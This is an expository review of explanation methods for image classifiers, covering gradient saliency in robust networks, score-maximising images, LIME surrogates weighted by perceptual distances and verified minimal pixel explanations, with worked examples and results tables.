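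Following an ordinary network's gradient to raise a category's score generally produces a grainy copy of the original image. Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2019 that doing the same with an adversarially trained network produces images that clearly resemble the category. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found these "perceptually aligned gradients" under randomised smoothing, which suggests that they come from robustness in general rather than from one training method.

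*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), however, reports aligned gradients for moderately robust classifiers but not for weakly or excessively robust ones. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the excessively robust classifiers also lost accuracy. The paper measures alignment by comparing each gradient with an independent estimate of the direction that would make the image more probable, as a proxy for asking people what they see in the gradients.

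Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that training classifiers directly to have aligned gradients made them significantly more robust to attacks.

A saliency map can look meaningful without being faithful to the classifier. By definition, any network's gradient accurately describes how its score responds to tiny changes in the image. If an ordinary network's map is noisy, its score does respond to scattered pixels, and a tidier map from a robust network would describe the wrong classifier. Ganz and colleagues also show that developers can train a classifier so that its gradients look meaningful. This training made their classifiers more robust, but a robust classifier can still rely on the wrong part of a picture.

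Even an accurate gradient can fail to show what a decision depends on. Suppose a classifier's score is min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ measure two signs of a dog and both equal 1. The gradient is zero for both, because a slight change to either leaves the score at 1, yet removing both signs would reduce the score to 0. A perceptual metric can't correct this, since it only rescales the gradient, which is zero.

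### Images that maximise a category's score

A program can also build an image from scratch to show what a classifier responds to. If s(x) is the score for a category, it maximises

s(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where 0 stands for mid-grey and the L2 penalty keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. There is no original photograph here, so the penalty measures the distance from a blank grey image.

The penalty does not make the result look natural. If the score is roughly w · x, the best image is w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the gradient that is just as grainy. For two neighbouring pixels with w = (4, −2) and λ = ½, the best image is (4, −2) in arbitrary units, a sharp jump from light to dark. Its squared L2 norm is 20, the same as for the smoother pair (4, 2), so the penalty does not discourage the jump.

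A natural-image prior is a term that favours images with the statistics of photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Subtracting 3.5(x₁ − x₂)² from the objective changes the best image in the example to (1.2, 0.8). The average of the two pixels is still 1, but the difference between them falls from 6 to 0.4. A generator of realistic images is a much stronger prior, and a search through its latent codes can produce a convincing image of a dog.

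A stronger prior makes the image less informative about the classifier. A generator will draw a dog's ears whether or not they affect the classifier's output, just as it can add irrelevant changes to a counterfactual image.

In their survey, Huang and colleagues claimed that a mismatch between distances makes networks hard to explain, and cited the unnatural images that gradient-based methods produce. The two-pixel example shows that the L2 penalty is partly responsible for these images, because it doesn't discourage grainy patterns. But the contrast that Kaur and colleagues describe is between networks, so the graininess must also depend on what the classifier has learned.

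### Surrogate models

LIME, a popular method, explains one decision by fitting a simple model, called a surrogate, to the classifier's behaviour near the image. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches painted over in their average colour, and runs the classifier on them. Finally, it fits the surrogate, a linear model that predicts the category's probability from which patches remain. Each patch's coefficient is its importance.

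Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. If D is the distance between the original x and a copy z, the weight of the copy is

exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME usually takes D to be the cosine distance between two lists, one with a 1 for every patch and the other with a 0 for each hidden patch. If k of n patches remain, this distance is 1 − √(k/n). Hiding 19 of 100 patches always gives a distance of 0.1, whichever patches they are. Painting over clear sky in its average colour therefore counts as much as painting over a lighthouse, even though the first change may be invisible.

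Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, proposed using perceptual distances for these weights. They noticed that distorting an image can change its explanation even when the classifier's probabilities stay similar, and found that perceptual distances made the explanations more coherent.

Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, tested two changes to LIME. They replaced cosine distance with multi-scale SSIM, computed on the altered pictures themselves. They also altered patches with noise, blur or a change of contrast instead of painting them over, so that the copies looked more like real photographs. They used a Vision Transformer as the classifier and 25 pictures from TID2008, a dataset for testing image-quality measures. For each kind of distortion, they explained 100 distorted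 pictures (each original at four strengths) and measured how far these explanations were from those of the clean pictures.

The explanations of clean and distorted pictures were closer on average with multi-scale SSIM than with cosine distance, for every distortion and every way of altering the patches. The choice of alteration had a less consistent effect. Under cosine distance, matching the alteration to the distortion, for example by blurring patches when the picture was blurred, did as well as or better than ordinary LIME. This advantage seemed to disappear under multi-scale SSIM.

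Kleinlein and colleagues measured consistency, which is a limited sign of quality. Explanations that gave every patch an importance of zero would be perfectly consistent. Their measure sums squared differences in importance without adjusting for the size of the importances, so dividing every importance by ten would make the explanations look a hundred times closer. Changing the distance can shrink the importances, because it changes the weights, and the ridge regression that fits the surrogate shrinks its coefficients more when the weights are small. Some of the improvement could therefore come from smaller importances.

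If blur makes the classifier rely on a different part of the picture, a faithful explanation should change, so consistency isn't always desirable. A better test of a distance would be how well the surrogates it produces predict the classifier's output on new altered images.

### Pixels that provably fix the answer

LIME estimates importance from a sample, so its result has no guarantee. Another kind of explanation is a set of pixels whose values provably determine the classifier's answer. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives a version that needs no distance measure. In its example, a rule-based program predicts whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table. If there are some other customers and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes, it predicts "yes", whatever the price, the weather or the type of food.

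Such a guarantee is usually too demanding for images, because the remaining pixels could then show anything at all. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, therefore limit how far the other pixels can move. Let A be the set of fixed pixels. It is an explanation if

x′ = x on A and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε ⇒ C(x′) = C(x),

where the norm is L1, L2 or L-infinity. The set must also be minimal, which means that the guarantee would fail if any pixel were left out. There may still be a smaller set made up of different pixels.

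VeriX starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them one at a time. For each pixel, it runs a verifier to check whether changing that pixel and those already freed, within the budget, could alter the label. If not, VeriX frees the pixel. Otherwise the pixel joins A, and the verifier's counterexample serves as a counterfactual image. The order affects the size of A. On handwritten digits with a budget of 5%, A averaged 181 of the 784 pixels when VeriX started with those that affected the classifier least, and 294 when the order was random.

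Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, which selects whole segments of an image that should be enough to preserve the label. Anchors took 13 seconds per digit and VeriX took 175, but the sets from Anchors averaged 495 pixels. When they replaced the rest of each digit image with parts of 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations kept the label every time. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but the comparison is uneven because VeriX's guarantee covers changes of up to 5% per pixel, and putting another image in the background can change pixels far more.

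### How the norm and the budget change the set

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, use a small classifier that makes the role of the distance easy to check. It takes three numbers and answers 1 if

0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃,

and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), which gets the answer 1. The table shows how many of the three values a minimal explanation has to fix.

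| Budget | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At a budget of 1.5, x₁ has to be fixed under all three distances, because it could otherwise drop to 0. With x₁ fixed at 1, the answer changes only if x₂ + x₃ rises from 2 to above 4. Under L1, x₂ and x₃ share the budget and their sum can reach only 3.5, so fixing x₁ is enough. The sum can reach 4.12 under L2 and 5 under L-infinity, so either x₂ or x₃ must also be fixed.

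The same example shows how these explanations are related to adversarial examples. Under L-infinity at 1.5, an attacker can change the answer by moving x₁ alone or by moving x₂ and x₃ together. Each explanation, {x₁, x₂} or {x₁, x₃}, blocks both attacks by fixing at least one value from each. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this always holds. (They also state that the number of explanations never falls as the budget grows, but their example contradicts this. Under L-infinity, fixing any one of the three values is enough at 0.35, while at 1 only x₁ will do.)

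If the budget is too small for any adversarial example, the only minimal explanation is the empty set, as Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) note in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*. This happened with an image of a 0 in the VeriX experiments. As Wu and colleagues reduced the budget from 100% to 5%, more and more pixels became free to vary, and at 1% all of them were. An empty set means that the classifier is robust within that budget, but it doesn't explain why the classifier answered "0".

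A useful explanation therefore needs a budget large enough to change the classifier's answer, and for a robust classifier the changes may be plainly visible. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) used L-infinity budgets of 0.25 for digits, with networks trained to resist changes of 0.2, and 8/255 or 16/255 for CIFAR-10, with networks trained to resist 2/255. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the budget for digits allows clearly visible changes.

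The size of the set also depends on the verifier. If the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, the standard method keeps that pixel fixed, since freeing it might be unsafe. De Palma and colleagues put such pixels in a separate "unknown" group and let them vary in later checks, which makes it easier to find images that change the label. The guarantee then holds as long as the pixels in both the set and the unknown group stay fixed. The table shows averages over ten images for the smaller network (about 25,000 activations) and over three for the larger (230,000).

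| Network and images | Budget | Standard: pixels | Standard: time | New: label change found | New: unknown | New: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, digits | 0.25 | 248 | 45 min | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| Smaller, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 2.5 h | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| Larger, digits | 0.25 | 452 | 4.0 h | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| Larger, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 h | 467 | 266 | 1.8 h |

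The standard method found no label changes, so every pixel in its sets was there because the verifier could not determine whether the label could change. A large set may therefore reflect the verifier's limits more than the classifier's behaviour. In one example, De Palma and colleagues consider the standard set too large to be meaningful, while the pixels with a known label change suggest a recognisable way of turning the digit into another.

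These methods have nevertheless become much more practical. Huang and Marques-Silva put the earlier limit at networks with about 20 activations, and they explained aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) attributes the progress to replacing a guarantee for all inputs with a local one, which existing robustness tools can check. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Wu, Li and colleagues cut the time needed to explain digit classifications by 90%, partly by testing pixels in batches. They also found that the size of the explanation helps flag wrong answers and unfamiliar images. *FAME* (2026) describes a version of their batch search that lets the user choose the verifier.

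### Where a perceptual distance is needed

A proved explanation needs only a stated distance, which does not have to match human perception. The claim "these 181 pixels determine the classifier's answer if no other pixel changes by more than 5%" is precise, and its truth does not depend on what people can see. It becomes a claim about perception only if someone adds that the 5% changes are invisible, or that they include every change a viewer would overlook. Either addition would need support from experiments with people.

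Current verifiers cannot handle a full perceptual ball, but they could handle part of the idea. Izza and Marques-Silva allow extra constraints on which inputs are considered, and these could give each pixel its own limit on how much it may change, small in clear sky and larger in foliage. A verifier that works with intervals can handle unequal ones just as easily. Separate limits would account for masking, but not for small shifts of the whole picture.

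A saliency map only needs its units stated, unless it is meant to show the effect of equally visible changes. An image built to maximise a score has no original to stay close to, so building it requires a model of natural images, which a measure that compares two pictures doesn't provide.

The case for a perceptual distance is strongest for LIME, because its weights are meant to reflect how much each copy differs from the original, and counting hidden patches measures this only crudely. But the surrogate has to imitate the classifier, not the viewer. If a faint change to a patch greatly alters the classifier's output, a distance that is insensitive to faint changes will be almost zero for the altered copy, and the linear model may fit badly.
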